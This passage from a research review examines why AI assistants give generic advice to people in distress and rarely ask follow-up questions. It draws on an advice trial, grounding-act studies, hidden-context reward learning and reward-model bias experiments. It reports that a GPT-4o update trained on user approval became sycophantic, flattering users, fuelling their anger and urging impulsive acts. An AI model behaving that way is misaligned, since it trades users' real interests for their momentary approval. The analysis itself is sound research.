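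The same raters also ranked the replies by their likely long-term impact, and the models' lead grew. These rankings are forecasts by strangers, so they don't show whether anyone benefited later. The researchers told raters to consider feasibility, and also to imagine that the person followed the advice consistently for the next few months. Stock advice looks very good on that assumption, since even "protect your sleep" would be excellent advice for the new parent if they could follow it.

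### A trial that checked weeks later

Few studies of AI support measure its later effects. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), for example, measured outcomes immediately after support for minor everyday troubles, and acknowledge that they don't know how long the effects last. The main exception is a randomised trial from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population and followed up about 95% of them two to three weeks later.

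Each participant first chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that area. The researchers then assigned participants at random to one of nine groups, all of which talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. In eight groups the conversation was about the participant's problem. These groups covered every combination of three instructions to the model, each of which could be on or off:

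- emphasise safety and draw on established psychological methods;
- give concrete, actionable advice instead of general advice;
- use personal information, namely the participant's demographics, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem.

The ninth group, the control, discussed a hobby or interest. At each stage, the researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety, work and similar subjects into one well-being score.

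| Outcome | Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | Personal problem (75.6%) against hobby (59.5%) | +0.16 | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| Followed the advice | With personal information (77.7%) against without (73.6%) | +0.04 | 0.002 to 0.08 |
| Well-being straight after | Personal problem against hobby | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Well-being 2–3 weeks later | Personal problem against hobby | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
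| Well-being 2–3 weeks later | With personal information against without | +0.05 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Well-being 2–3 weeks later | Problem with personal information against hobby | about 0 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

About three quarters of the people who had discussed a problem later said they had followed the advice, including 62% of those with the most severe problems. Yet two or three weeks after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem were no better off than those who had talked about a hobby, and they had felt slightly worse right after it. Bad advice probably doesn't explain this, since the researchers' checks found possible harm in only 0.09% of the model's messages, and a filter blocked those before participants saw them.

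People who followed the advice reported more benefit than people who didn't, by about one point on a five-point scale. This doesn't prove that the advice worked, because the gap was just as large in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. Perhaps acting on any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better for other reasons. The participants decided for themselves whether to follow the advice, so the trial can't separate these explanations.

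### What the null result means for generic advice

The trial is good evidence that people's willingness to act on advice is a poor guide to whether it will improve their well-being. The 95% interval for the later difference between people who discussed a problem and those who discussed a hobby is −0.07 to 0.04. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so any average advantage of discussing a problem was probably very small.

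The trial does not show that the advice did nothing, because the control conversations also contained advice, about 0.4 pieces per exchange. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the researchers could not measure the effect of talking to one. Average well-being returned roughly to where it had started, but nobody knows where it would have been without the conversations.

The trial also did not compare generic advice with tailored advice in the sense used here. The closest it came was testing an instruction to use personal information, which slightly raised well-being at follow-up and made people a little more likely to follow the advice. Even so, the personalised conversations did no better than conversations about hobbies. The true effect of tailoring could be larger, because participants without this feature could still explain their circumstances during the 20 minutes, and many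 may have received partly tailored advice as a result. The exhausted user who gets a stock reply to a single message has not had that chance to explain.

The instruction to give actionable advice had no detectable effect on whether people followed the advice or how they felt afterwards. This result may not contradict the Manchester and Durham experiments, because the two projects measured different things at different times, and in the trial the instruction barely changed what the model wrote. It raised the density of advice by an estimated 0.02, compared with a difference of 0.52 between problem and hobby conversations. GPT-4o apparently gave people concrete suggestions with or without the instruction.

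A smaller finding was that participants were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. Stock advice, such as to sleep more, surprises few people, so they may be less likely to follow it. The researchers didn't control how surprising the advice was, so this is only a correlation.

Finally, a broad well-being score could miss a narrow benefit. If the overworked employee persuades their manager to hire a replacement, they may feel no better until the new person starts, which could easily take more than three weeks. Most participants also had less serious problems than people in clinical studies. The trial is evidence that one ordinary advice conversation doesn't make the average person noticeably happier, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the right answer would help a particular person with a particular problem.

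### When approval entered training

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' approval. It began to roll the update back three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

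The update had added, among other changes, a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. Before release, the model did well on the usual tests, and users who tried it in a small comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

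The users pressing those buttons knew their own circumstances, but that didn't prevent the problem, because they could rate a reply before finding out whether it helped. The exhausted user can feel relieved by a kind and sensible reply and give it a thumbs-up as soon as they have read it. By the time they find out that going to bed earlier hasn't helped, the conversation is several weeks old, and few people would go back to change their rating. They might also blame themselves for not following the advice properly.

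Immediate approval still matters, because comfort in a bad moment is a benefit in itself and a thumbs-down often identifies a bad reply. But immediate ratings reflect what people can appreciate on first reading, such as warmth, clarity and plausible advice, while later benefit also depends on whether the advice deals with the cause of the problem. These ratings would therefore hardly distinguish two replies that are equally appealing at first but can differ greatly in later benefit.

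The GPT-4o case is better evidence about approval than about generic replies, because OpenAI withdrew the model for sycophancy, and sycophantic replies need not be generic. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so its account isn't enough to determine how much the feedback buttons contributed. But the case does show that a developer can train on signs of approval, see more approval in its tests, and end up with a model that is worse for its users.

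### How far the premise holds

One of the two claims in the first premise is that raters tend to like generic replies. This is fairly well supported for ordinary readers judging one reply at a time. Readers gave high marks to replies that mostly followed a template, and people in the Manchester and Durham experiments found comfort in concrete advice that would suit almost anyone. The evidence is weaker for professional raters and for sadness, and it comes mostly from older models.

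None of these studies tested the other claim, that raters prefer generic replies to the tailored replies or questions a model could have offered instead. They compared models with people, and the human replies may have lost because they were colder, less clear or less practical. Nobody knows how those replies would have been rated if a model had rewritten them to fix these faults and kept the details specific to the person's situation. A proper test would have people describe their own problems, show them a generic reply and a tailored reply from the same model, ask which they prefer, and ask some weeks later how things turned out.

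None of this suggests that people dislike tailored advice, and the slightly better results with personal information in the UK trial suggest the opposite. But preference training can still reinforce generic advice if both candidates are stock replies and raters choose the warmer, more complete one.

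## Why preference data favour answers over questions

When a user describes distress, the best response is sometimes a question like "When did this start?" Assistants have mostly not asked such questions, and the way developers collect preference data may be one reason.

Questions of this kind are grounding acts, and *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three types of these acts. A clarifying question checks what someone meant, for example "Do you mean you're slower, or that you're making mistakes?" A follow-up question takes the message as understood and asks for more, as in "Has anything changed at home?" An acknowledgement is a message that only signals understanding, such as "I see". Shaikh and colleagues suggest putting "O.K." in front of a question to tell the first two types apart. "O.K., has anything changed at home?"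 sounds natural, while "O.K., do you mean you're slower?" sounds odd, so it is probably a clarifying question.

The exhausted user's message is easy to understand. It lacks a cause, so follow-up questions matter more here than clarifying ones.

### Judging a question before the answer

Raters usually make single-turn judgements, which means they rate a reply without seeing how the conversation continues. Suppose a rater compares the stock reply with one that asks when the exhaustion started and whether the user snores. The stock reply gives all its help immediately, but the questions only help once the user has answered and the assistant has replied again. To prefer the reply with questions, which is short and contains no advice, the rater has to imagine both the user's answer and what the assistant would do with it.

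Suppose a stock reply is worth 3 points to the user whatever the cause of their distress, a reply that fits the cause is worth 9, and the effort of answering a question subtracts 1 point. Asking first and then advising is worth 8 points in total. But a rater who scores only the first message would give the question −1 and the stock reply 3.

Raters who prefer immediate advice over a question are sometimes right, because the user may never reply. Suppose generic advice is worth 3, advice informed by the user's reply is worth 8, and an unanswered question is worth nothing. If the user replies with probability p, asking is worth 8p on average, which is more than 3 only when p is above 37.5%. Someone too tired to type another message is better off with generic advice than with a question. An assistant can also give some advice and then ask a question, which takes little of the user's time and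 still gives the rater advice to judge.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, put the same argument formally. Write θ for what the user is really after, q for their message, a for the assistant's reply and U for usefulness. A good assistant would maximise the expected value of

U(θ, q, the whole conversation),

but RLHF comes closer to maximising the expected value of

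U(θ, q, a),

with q and θ drawn from the annotators' work instead of from real users. Raters also have to guess θ, and they rarely see conversations in which an assistant asked something and then used the answer. Herlihy and colleagues offer this as a conjecture about training. Their experiments concern recommendations of films, gifts and plants, and they did not study how raters choose.

An automatic classifier found that more than 23% of a sample of 600 messages from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, lacked information critical to a good answer. One came from a person who didn't know why their friend barely talks to them any more. GPT-4 mostly answered directly, even when critical information was missing.

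People who experience the whole exchange seem to like being asked questions. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options. This group felt better understood and was more satisfied than the people who got a recommendation straight away. This fits the idea that raters prefer answers to questions because they judge the questions before seeing the rest of the exchange, although choosing an apartment is very different from seeking help when worn out.

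The same people spent less time checking the recommendation and were more likely to accept it unchanged, even when it broke one of their stated requirements. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposes letting raters see the next turn. That would remove one bias, but these results suggest it might also make raters less alert to bad advice.

### Human supporters and ChatGPT in the same conversations

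To measure how often models ask questions, Shaikh and colleagues used three collections of conversations between two people. The relevant one is ESConv, in which crowdworkers who had taken a short course in emotional support talked online with people seeking help. The researchers took 100 of these conversations and cut each to 22 messages. For each supporter message, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and told it to write the next message as the supporter. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the human and model messages, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own (an average F1 of 0.89 across the three collections).

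A model could ask questions as often as the human supporters but at the wrong moments. The researchers therefore also calculated Cohen's κ, which measures how closely the model and the supporter agreed on when to use an act, corrected for chance. On the scale used here, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. For comparison, when the researchers asked pairs of therapists and counsellors to write the next message in 50 of the same situations, κ for follow-up questions was about 36.

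| Writer | Follow-ups (% of turns) | κ for follow-ups | Acknowledgements (% of turns) | Clarifying questions (% of turns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9 | about 36 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 29.4 | 22 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 10.8 | 12 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 12.3 | 11 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, told to ask | 42.3 | 26 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

ChatGPT 3.5 asked follow-up questions in 10.8% of its turns, while human supporters did so in 27.9% of theirs. In one conversation, a person leaving for a new job says that friends at work are upset about it. The supporter calls this awkward and asks whether the person is happy about the new position. ChatGPT says it can understand why that would make the person feel down and offers reassurance. The reply is kind, but it gives ChatGPT no new information about whether the person wants to leave.

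Across all three collections, which also covered English lessons and requests for charity donations, ChatGPT's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. Part of that gap comes from acknowledgements, which count only if the message does nothing else. A message that begins "I understand" and then gives four suggestions doesn't count, so this part of the gap doesn't mean that ChatGPT's messages were cold.

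GPT-3.5 Instruct, which OpenAI trained with an older method, asked follow-up questions about as often as people did. OpenAI has not published enough about how it trained ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4 to explain why they asked far fewer. To test whether preference training was responsible, the researchers needed models they could compare before and after that training.

### Comparing models before and after preference training

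Chiu and colleagues could only conjecture that RLHF makes models advise instead of ask. Shaikh and colleagues tested the idea by training Mistral 7B, a small open model. They started with supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a collection of example conversations, and saved ten versions along the way. They then applied DPO, with preference data from UltraFeedback, to the version that agreed best with the supporters, and saved ten more. They had each version generate its own messages for the ESConv conversations.

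Supervised fine-tuning had no measurable effect on agreement with the human supporters, but agreement fell as DPO training went on. The correlations between the amount of DPO training and agreement (κ) were −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements, and all three were statistically significant.

These correlations measure how steadily agreement fell, not the size of the fall. For follow-up questions, κ fell from 18.5 in the fine-tuned model to 15.3 in the DPO model, a small change given the margin of error of about 8 points on each figure. The ten versions also came from a single training run, so they are not ten independent tests.

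DPO also had mixed effects on the raw rates of grounding acts in this model. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of turns, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1% and clarifying questions from 0.5% to 0.9%. The model asked for less information overall, and although it acknowledged people more often, the timing of its acknowledgements matched the supporters' choices less well.

The researchers then looked for a cause in the preference data. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of preferred replies contained at least one question, compared with 18.35% of dispreferred replies. With so many comparisons, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

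This difference is modest, but it is large enough for a reward model to learn. If the two replies in a pair contained questions independently of each other, a reply with a question would beat one without about 42 times in 100, and by the Bradley–Terry formula its score would be about 0.3 lower. But when one reply to a message contains a question, the other is probably more likely to contain one too, in which case the true penalty is larger.

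On its own, the count doesn't show that people dislike questions. The search was crude and also counted rhetorical questions, quiz questions that a user had requested and closing offers such as "Would you like more examples?" Replies with questions may have lost because they were worse in some other way. UltraFeedback's raters were also models, not people. The dataset covers all sorts of requests, so the raters' view of a question in reply to a coding problem may not apply when a user describes distress.

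### Models trained on human feedback

A second experiment addresses part of that objection. Shaikh and colleagues tested the Llama 7B versions of Archangel, a set of models that other researchers had trained to compare training methods. The preference data for these models came from people, through OpenAssistant, Anthropic's public comparisons and votes on Reddit. One version had been trained with DPO and another with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method common in RLHF.

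| Model | Follow-ups: % of turns (κ) | Acknowledgements: % of turns (κ) | Clarifying questions: % of turns (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, pretrained only | 15.6 (18) | 15.3 (23) | 3.0 (14) |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 15.2 (19) | 16.7 (29) | 2.2 (14) |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.2 (12) | 16.1 (18) | 2.1 (5) |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 12.1 (13) | 14.1 (20) | 2.6 (7) |

After training on human choices, follow-up questions fell by about a quarter with DPO and a fifth with PPO. This drop is the best evidence that preference training itself makes models ask less. Agreement with the supporters fell by between 31% and 64% for all three acts under both methods. Clarifying questions became slightly more common after PPO, but only by roughly four messages out of 1,100.

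Preference training doesn't account for most of the gap between models and human supporters in how often they ask follow-up questions. Llama 7B asked far fewer than the supporters even before any preference training. After DPO it was 16.7 percentage points behind them, and only 4 of those points, about a quarter, appeared during DPO. The equivalent share is about a fifth for PPO and a third for the Mistral model. These are small, old models, and the estimates are rough. Still, the argument depends heavily on its fourth premise, about other causes.

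The paper also gives no count of questions in the human preference data. The raters may have marked questions down, or they may have rewarded something that tends to displace questions, such as long, complete answers. Either would reduce follow-up questions, but adding more questions to the data would fix only the first problem.

### Telling a model to ask

ChatGPT 3.5 asked far more questions when instructed to, which suggests that preference training had not removed its ability to ask them. Shaikh and colleagues prompted it to ask clarifying and follow-up questions and acknowledge what people said, as a trained therapist would, without overdoing it. Follow-up questions rose from 10.8% of turns to 42.3%, about one and a half times the rate among human supporters.

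The researchers call the improvement in agreement minimal and conclude that prompting alone will have trouble closing the gap. That seems too pessimistic for follow-up questions, where κ more than doubled, from 12 to 26, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. The conclusion fits clarifying questions better, because the model asked a few more of them but its timing matched the supporters' choices slightly worse than chance.

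Asking too many questions is also a problem for someone in distress. A user who has just explained that a colleague left and that they now do both jobs needs help with what to say to their manager, not the question "And how long have you felt this way?" A developer who wants an assistant to ask at the right moments has to train it to answer once the user has given enough information, and a general instruction to ask more questions doesn't do that.

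### What happens in real chats

ESConv shows what models write when they play a supporter, which may differ from what they write for ordinary users. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studies real conversations from WildChat, a public set of chats with OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. It compares them with conversations from MultiWOZ, in which one person plays the assistant and helps another with tasks such as booking. GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages with reasonable accuracy (average F1 of 0.75).

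Assistants asked clarifying questions in only 2% of their turns, while users asked for clarification in 6% of theirs. Users also made follow-up requests 15.6 times as often as assistants did. In the conversations between people, the person being helped made them only 1.7 times as often as the person helping.

The evidence that models ask too little is weaker for clarifying questions than for follow-up questions. In MultiWOZ, the people who played assistants asked clarifying questions in 2% of turns, the same as the models. Their users had well-defined tasks, so there was probably less to clarify. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) also found that people rarely asked about ambiguous references in the task-based conversations it examined, while models sometimes did.

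The researchers labelled 45% of assistant turns in the real chats as "overresponses", which give more than the user asked for, compared with 5% of turns by people playing the assistant. The stock reply to the exhausted user resembles an overresponse because it offers several suggestions in case one fits. Offering several suggestions takes the place of asking a question, and it gives a rater more to approve of.

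It also leaves the user to correct misunderstandings. Users corrected the assistant in 18% of their turns and rephrased an earlier request in another 5%. In the conversations between people, corrections made up only 3% of users' turns. Once a WildChat conversation had started with a correction or a rephrasing, the chance that the user's next turn would be another rose from 12% to 30%. People with a coding problem may put up with this, but an exhausted person who gets irrelevant advice may close the window, leaving no correction in the logs.

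The researchers used their findings to build RIFTS, a test made up of about 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. Some messages need a clarifying or follow-up question, and others need only an answer. One is from a lifter who is unprepared for a competition a week away, and another is from a person whose friend won't help them. The tested models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right 96% of the time when no question was needed, but only about 2% of the time when one was.

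The 2% figure probably makes the failure look worse than it is. The researchers chose the messages using a model that predicted how the user would continue, and its predictions were only moderately better than chance (0.61, where 0.5 is chance). The test also treats a user's later follow-up as a sign that the assistant should have asked something, but a user who asks for a longer story may not have wanted any questions first. Still, the tested models answered almost every message immediately, including those that plainly lacked information.

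### Newer models ask more

Some models released in 2025 are much better at asking for missing information. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 500 artificial messages, each with an open question that left out crucial information. OpenAI's o3 model scored the replies and deducted points if, for example, the questions missed the most important unknown. The average score was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored below 10%. GPT-5, its "Thinking" version, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%.

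These scores measure the quality of replies as well as how often the models asked questions. They also depend heavily on the wording of the message. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67%, well above other models of its time, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit or a request to act as a helpful assistant. Tests of replies to distress often include a word limit, so some may have suppressed questions the model would otherwise have asked.

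More recent work suggests that models often fail to ask for missing information even when they can tell it is missing. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, on factual questions such as "Who was the president?", which has no single answer unless the user gives a year. When asked whether questions were ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When asked the questions directly, they nearly always answered without seeking clarification. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie attribute this to training that rewards answers, but they did not test that explanation.

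Assistants can also ask too many questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores whole conversations on whether the user gets the right answer, with deductions for extra turns. K2-Think V2 had a fairly high success rate but a strongly negative overall score, because it took too many turns and accumulated penalties. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 came closest to the best possible score.

The improvement in 2025 shows that the bias against questions isn't permanent. Developers routinely apply preference training to assistants, so a model can evidently go through it and still ask questions, at least if the developer wants it to. *HumanAgencyBench* can't show whether the developers changed the raters' instructions, the example replies or something else.

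None of these tests of newer models focuses on people in distress. Every message in the *HumanAgencyBench* test of clarifying questions asks for something and leaves out a detail needed to provide it, whereas a user who writes "I've been exhausted for weeks" hasn't asked for anything. An assistant that has learned to notice missing details in requests may not notice any here, because a sympathetic reply with some tips already looks complete.

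## Why a reward model that cannot see the user's circumstances favours the safe average

Even if raters knew exactly why each user was exhausted and always chose the reply that would help most, a reward model trained on their choices could give its highest score to generic advice. The raters would know whether the cause was a baby, snoring or a colleague leaving, but the reward model receives only the message and the replies.

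*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In the paper's example, a company trains an assistant to help students apply to college and asks its customers which replies they prefer. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model has no data on income, so it learns to give lower scores to replies that mention the grant. Most students then get slightly better replies, but low-income students miss information they badly need.

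The most important fact hidden from the reward model is why the exhausted user is exhausted. Users who rate replies to their own messages often know the cause, but paid raters don't. They may imagine one, and a rater with small children will probably picture a different user than a rater who has just quit an overloaded job. Either way, the reward model has to learn a single score for each reply from choices that people made for different reasons.

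Disagreements like this seem to be common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined human-labelled preference datasets and traced most disagreements to factors such as underspecified tasks and the style of the replies. These findings suggest that much of the disagreement has identifiable causes, although developers usually treat it as random noise.

### Why the number of wins decides the ranking

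Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks replies by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. The Borda count of reply a is its average chance of beating the alternatives:

B(a) = average, over the other replies b, of P(rater prefers a to b).

Each probability is itself an average over the hidden facts. The theorem states that reply a gets a higher score than reply b exactly when B(a) is greater than B(b). (The original definition also compares each reply with itself and counts a tie, which doesn't change the order.)

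The reason lies in how training sets the scores. With the Bradley–Terry formula, and ignoring a small technical correction, the loss is lowest when every reply a satisfies

sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of P(rater prefers a to b).

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for the reply, and the right side is the number the reply actually gets. A reply with more actual wins must also have more predicted wins, and therefore a higher score.

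A reply earns one win whether a rater finds it slightly better than the alternative or finds that it solves their whole problem. A reply that is acceptable in every case can therefore outrank one that is excellent in some cases and useless in others.

The proof includes an example with three options. The first is worth 10 in 60% of cases and nothing in the rest, for an average of 6. The second is worth 3 in 90% of cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 2.8. The third is always worth 2. The first option beats each of the others 60% of the time. The second beats the first 40% of the time and the third 90% of the time, for an average of 65%. The reward model therefore ranks the second option highest, even though the first is worth more than twice as much on average and would win a majority vote against either of the others.

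The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random with equal probability, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Real reward models have limited data and must generalise from one message to another, so the result describes only a tendency in them. The argument also applies to DPO under the same assumptions.

Hidden context can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if it adds the same kind of random variation to every option's value, the ranking generally matches the ranking by average value. Replies to the exhausted user don't meet this condition. The value of a stock list hardly depends on why the user is tired, but advice about sharing night feeds is very useful to the new parent and nearly worthless to the other two users.

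### A worked example

This example uses invented values to illustrate the theorem. Suppose the three causes of exhaustion are equally likely and raters compare five replies: one tailored to each cause, a generic list, and a question. A tailored reply is worth 1 if it fits the cause and 0 if it doesn't, the list is always worth 0.2, and the question is always worth 0.1. Raters know the cause, choose the more valuable reply, and split ties evenly.

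| Reply | Value: newborn | Value: sleep apnoea | Value: two jobs | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice for a new parent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 42% |
| Advice to get a sleep test | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 42% |
| Advice on talking to the manager | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 42% |
| Generic list | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 75% |
| Question | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |

The generic list always beats the question, and it beats each tailored reply in the two cases out of three where that reply doesn't fit. Its average win rate against the four other responses is (1 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 4, or 75%. The question always loses to the list but beats each tailored reply two times in three, so it averages 50%. A tailored reply wins a third of the time against the list or the question and half the time against either of the other tailored replies, so it averages (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2)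 / 4, or about 42%.

So the reward model gives the generic list the highest score and the tailored replies the lowest, although a tailored guess is worth more on average. The list still scores highest even if raters never see some of the other replies.

Asking the user is a better policy than giving the list or guessing, since a guess would be wrong two times in three. Suppose raters judge the question only after the user has answered it and received advice that fits, which makes it worth 0.9. The question then always beats the list and beats each tailored reply two times in three, so it wins 75% of its comparisons and the list drops to 50%. Raters who judge a single turn can't see this value, so the reward model doesn't learn it.

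### When the generic list stops winning

The list ranks first only if a wrong guess is worth less than the list. If the assistant adds some general advice to each tailored reply, so that even a wrong guess is worth 0.3, each tailored reply beats the list every time and wins 75% of its comparisons overall, while the list wins 25% and the question none. Whether wrong guesses are worse than stock advice has to be tested, but they probably are when the assistant gives nothing but the guess, since a new parent who gets a reply about sleep tests has to explain everything from the beginning.

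The raters must also know the cause or assume one. A paid rater who thought all three causes equally likely and compared the responses' average values would choose a tailored guess over the list. Real raters might not, because a guess with no support in the message can look careless. But if each rater assumes one cause, and the three causes are assumed equally often, the win rates match those in the table.

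Finally, the message must give little information about the cause. Let p be the probability, given what the user wrote, that the cause is the second job, and let the other two causes share the remaining probability equally. The generic list still wins 75% of its comparisons for every value of p, while the advice about the manager wins

(3.5p + 0.5) / 4

of its comparisons. This is more than 75% once p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. But the average value of the advice is p, which exceeds the list's 0.2 once p is above 20%. Between 20% and 71%, then, the reward model prefers the list even though the tailored advice is worth more on average. These thresholds depend on the invented values and on which five replies raters compare.

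If the user writes, "I've been doing two jobs since my colleague left in the spring," p is close to 1 and the advice about the manager wins nearly every comparison. The theorem therefore predicts fewer generic replies when the message gives details about the user, which researchers can test by adding them.

Hidden context is a poor explanation when the assistant gives generic advice to a user who has described their circumstances, as it did with the simulated client in the Brown University study who had hurt their mother.

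### Do reward models prefer vague replies?

Researchers have not tested the theorem's prediction on distress disclosures, but there is direct evidence that some reward models favour vague replies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how five features of replies affect models' preferences: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It defined vagueness as making many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the specific reply is that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague reply is that exercise helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being.

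For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite replies to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the results to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority choice. They tested four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preference data, and three language models acting as judges.

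The reward models chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs, considerably more often than people did. Their choices about vagueness differed from the human majority's more than half the time, which is slightly worse than chance. They also chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often.

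Preference data could partly explain why reward models favour generic advice. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data, when only one reply was formatted as a list, people chose that reply 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims may also do well in preference data because they are hard to prove wrong. This is plausible for advice about distress, since hardly anyone would object to "look after yourself".

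The vagueness experiment has important limits. Its questions were about research on language processing, and the human judges were the researchers who ran it, because the questions needed expertise. Specific answers are clearly better for such questions, but a specific answer to the exhausted user may address the wrong problem. Generic advice is also not always vague, since the breathing instructions are precise but suit almost anyone. A stock list resembles the experiment's vague replies mainly because it mentions many things and explores none of them.

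The experiment also measures a different problem from the one in the theorem. In the worked example, the reward model correctly learns choices that favour the safe reply. In the experiment, reward models favoured vague replies more than people did, which suggests that they exaggerated or misread patterns in their training data. An assistant could have both problems.

Some models have the opposite weakness. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that concrete details that seem informative but are misleading could sway judges. Language models fine-tuned as judges were more susceptible than general-purpose ones. Reward models trained on larger, better-curated data, including a newer Skywork series, were more robust to bias in general. Current reward models may therefore have a weaker preference for vagueness than older Skywork models did.

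### Length and uncertainty

A bias towards length could lead reward models to favour the stock reply, since a long list is easier to write than a long question. Length remains a concern in recent work, though not all newer models favour longer replies. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on pairs in which people preferred the shorter reply and that reply had no more formatting than the other.

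*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each model compared an incorrect answer with a correct one, which was either about 171 words long or padded to about 477. An older model chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer ones chose it less often, apparently because their developers had overcorrected with training data meant to remove the preference for long answers. We therefore can't assume that a preference for long answers contributes to generic advice in current assistants.

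The same paper also reports a bias against uncertainty, which may matter more here. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Among wrong answers, all five models preferred those without such a phrase.

A careful assistant has to be tentative with the exhausted user. "This could be sleep apnoea, though I can't tell from what you've said" is tailored and honest, but it contains the kind of hedge that these models scored lower. "Try to protect your sleep" is reasonable advice for almost anyone, so it needs no hedge. However, the tests used questions with known answers, and a reward model might score hedging differently in a conversation about distress.

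### Retraining against vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the bias by adding examples to the training data. They took comparisons in which neither reply was vague, had GPT-4o write a vague version of the losing reply, and trained the reward models to prefer the winning reply to the vague one. The models then chose vague replies about 30 percentage points less often, and their disagreement with people fell by about 23 points. Their scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

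For the exhausted user, this would lower the score of a vague list without helping the reward model identify the right specific reply. It could also encourage confident guesses. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Bias Substitution* that training against one bias can strengthen another. When they penalised length while training a small Llama model, its replies became shorter but also overconfident, and it answered open-ended factual questions less accurately. A short, confident reply about the wrong cause could be worse for the user than the stock list.

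### Reward models that represent disagreement

Another remedy is to keep track of hidden context instead of averaging over it. In distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores. One version gives reply a a mean μₐ and a standard deviation sₐ, and predicts that

P(rater prefers a to b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²)),

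where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range suggests that the value of the reply depends on something the reward model doesn't have.

The researchers tested DPL on Anthropic's public comparisons, some labelled for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the comparisons by the other standard, so that the message no longer revealed which standard applied. When the data used only one standard, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in value for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. The figure fell to 53% when the two were mixed, so DPL detected the missing information without any labels for it.

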